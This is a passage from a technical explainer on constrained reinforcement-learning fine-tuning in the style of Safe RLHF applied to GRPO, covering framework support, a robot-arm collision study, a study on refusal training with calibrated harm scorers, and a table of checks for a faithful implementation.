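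Liu, Dong and colleagues also found that halving the weight on the length reward barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better, raising GDPO's AIME score from 53.1% to 57.7%, though more responses exceeded the limit. The safety equivalent would be to reward helpfulness only when a response is safe, which is close to what the Qwen team's hybrid reward does.

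GDPO quickly became available for the main training frameworks. verl includes it among its built-in methods for computing advantages, and NeMo RL added support on 12 March 2026 with an example configuration for maths. NVlabs' *GDPO* project page provides a modified copy of TRL 0.18.0. A developer who wants Constrained GRPO can reuse this code for the separate normalisation, but must add the limit, the running violation rate and the multiplier update. verl's built-in methods for computing advantages don't include a Lagrangian option, but developers can register their own methods.

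### Robot collisions

*SafeDojo* (2026), from Peking University and four other institutions, applies the constraint to a robot arm that has to pick up and move objects without hitting obstacles. The paper credits Constrained GRPO as the inspiration. The arm practises inside a video model that predicts what each movement would look like, to avoid damaging a real robot during training. One small network estimates task progress from the predicted frames, and another estimates the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step.

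For every task, the program samples 16 trajectories. It normalises reward and cost separately, subtracts $\eta$ times the normalised cost, and updates the multiplier:

$$\eta\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \eta+0.05\,(\bar c-0.2)\big)$$

A trajectory's cost is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so hundreds of safe steps don't hide a brief but likely collision. The same approach could keep a long, harmless introduction from lowering the cost of a chatbot response that contains a few dangerous sentences.

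When obstacles were near the target object, the method completed tasks without a collision 8.25 percentage points more often than the best alternative. When obstacles were elsewhere along the arm's path, a placement the training had not covered, the method was only competitive with the best alternative that used no video model. Unlike the experiments by Girgis and colleagues, this experiment has all the defining parts of Safe RLHF, including the learned cost, but the harm is physical contact rather than text.

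### Harmful requests and a biased scorer

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) used constrained GRPO to train Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads text and images, to refuse harmful requests. The constraints were that it help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. A frozen 4-billion-parameter model estimated the probability that each response was harmful or a refusal.

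The standard form of GRPO failed in an especially clear way. On a harmful prompt, the reward was $1-p$, where $p$ is the estimated probability of harm. Subtracting a penalty of $\lambda p$ gives

$$r=1-(1+\lambda)\,p$$

GRPO's normalisation then removes the factor $1+\lambda$ completely. The multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the model became no safer.

The table gives the share of harmful responses to 1,037 adversarial prompts, averaged over three runs. Calibration corrects the scorer's estimates before the program compares them with the limits.

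| How GRPO computes advantages | No limits | Limits, raw scores | Limits, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine, then normalise | 8.9% | – | 10.2% |
| Normalise, then combine | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Combine and subtract the average, without dividing | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |

Normalising first worked best, as Girgis and colleagues would expect. Their softmax weights could have been a problem here, however, because reward and cost are mirror images on these prompts. With a single constraint, weights that add up to 1 would give the same advantages for any multiplier. Han let the multiplier exceed 1 instead. Leaving out the division also worked, but it had ruined the output format in the tool-calling test, so its effect evidently depends on the rewards.

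The scorer's calibration mattered about as much as the form of the advantage. The scorer ranked responses well, but its average predicted probability of refusal on harmless training prompts was 18%, when the labelled rate was 2%. The refusal limit therefore always appeared to be exceeded, and its multiplier kept pushing the model away from refusals while the harm limit pushed towards them.

If the scorer's average is too high by $b$ and the multiplier settles between zero and its cap, the true rate ends up at the limit minus $b$. With a limit of 10% and a bias of 16 points, that would be an impossible −6%, so the multiplier rises until something else stops it. If the scorer's average is too low by 5 points, the model can settle at a true rate of 15% and still appear to meet the same limit. Li and colleagues found a similar gap between learned and true averages in Safe RLHF's cost model.

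To confirm the explanation, Han distorted another scorer's probabilities without changing their order. Raising them to the power 0.3 made them larger and drove both multipliers to their cap of 10 in every run. Cubing them made them smaller and left both multipliers at zero, with the harm rate no lower than without limits. A correction fitted to about 200 labels per question reduced the original scorer's bias to about one percentage point. The correction gives many responses identical scores, which removes differences the reward depends on, so it worked best when applied only to the penalty and the comparison with the limit.

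The study also bears on whether Safe RLHF's changing multiplier is better than a well-chosen fixed weight. With the second scorer, the multiplier peaked at 2.0 and then settled at about 1.4, and the harm rate was 7.6%. A fixed weight of 2 gave a statistically indistinguishable 8.1%, but a fixed weight of 1.42 gave 12.0%. The higher multiplier early in training seems to have mattered, at least in a run as short as 80 steps. This comparison used one run per setting, and in another run the limit made almost no difference (9.8% compared with 10.0%).

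The gain in safety came with slightly more over-refusal. Refusals of 100 unseen harmless requests rose from 1.3% with standard GRPO to 4.0% with calibrated limits. Instructing the original model to decline harmful requests, with no training, reduced the harm rate to 5.0% but made the model refuse 25% of the same harmless requests. The absolute harm rates depend on the judge. A judge given the images rated 12.6% of one calibrated model's responses harmful, compared with 7.1% for the main judge, which was given only text.

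Han's selection of training prompts avoided most of the all-unsafe groups. From 598 candidates, Han found 130 on which the original model gave both harmful and harmless responses, and trained on 120 of them. The results therefore provide little evidence about prompts on which a model always fails.

This is the closest test to Safe RLHF's original purpose, but it doesn't test a text-only chatbot, and no public code for it has turned up. Liu, Wu and colleagues ran a small text-only Pythia experiment that used the Beaver models, but they trained with PPO.

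### Checks for a faithful port

A developer can detect most of these faults with a few inexpensive checks. The first two need no training at all.

| Check | Expected result | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the four-response example with equal weights | Advantages of 0.32, −0.50, 0.09 and 0.09 | 1.73 for the very detailed answer |
| Raise the multiplier while keeping the responses fixed | Cost has more influence on the update, within groups or between prompts | The advantages don't change |
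| Compare the scorer's average with a few hundred human labels | A gap much smaller than the limit | A gap as large as the limit |
| Record the share of groups with only unsafe responses | It falls during training | It stays constant while the multiplier rises |
| Start from a model that already meets the limit | The multiplier falls to zero or close to it | The multiplier keeps rising |
| Train with several different limits | Violations on unseen prompts fall as the limit gets stricter | The rate hardly changes |
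| Test harmless requests that sound dangerous | Few additional refusals | Safety improves only because the model refuses more |

If the multiplier can exceed 1, the advantages grow with it, and a fixed KL penalty in the loss becomes weaker relative to them. Safe RLHF's division by $1+\lambda$ and the softmax weights both prevent this.

The most direct check is to run the 2023 code and the new version side by side, with the same starting model, prompts, cost model and limit. The multipliers needn't match, because a multiplier on normalised cost is on a different scale from one on raw cost. But if the limit is binding, the average cost should settle close to it in both runs, and the two models' rewards should be about the same.
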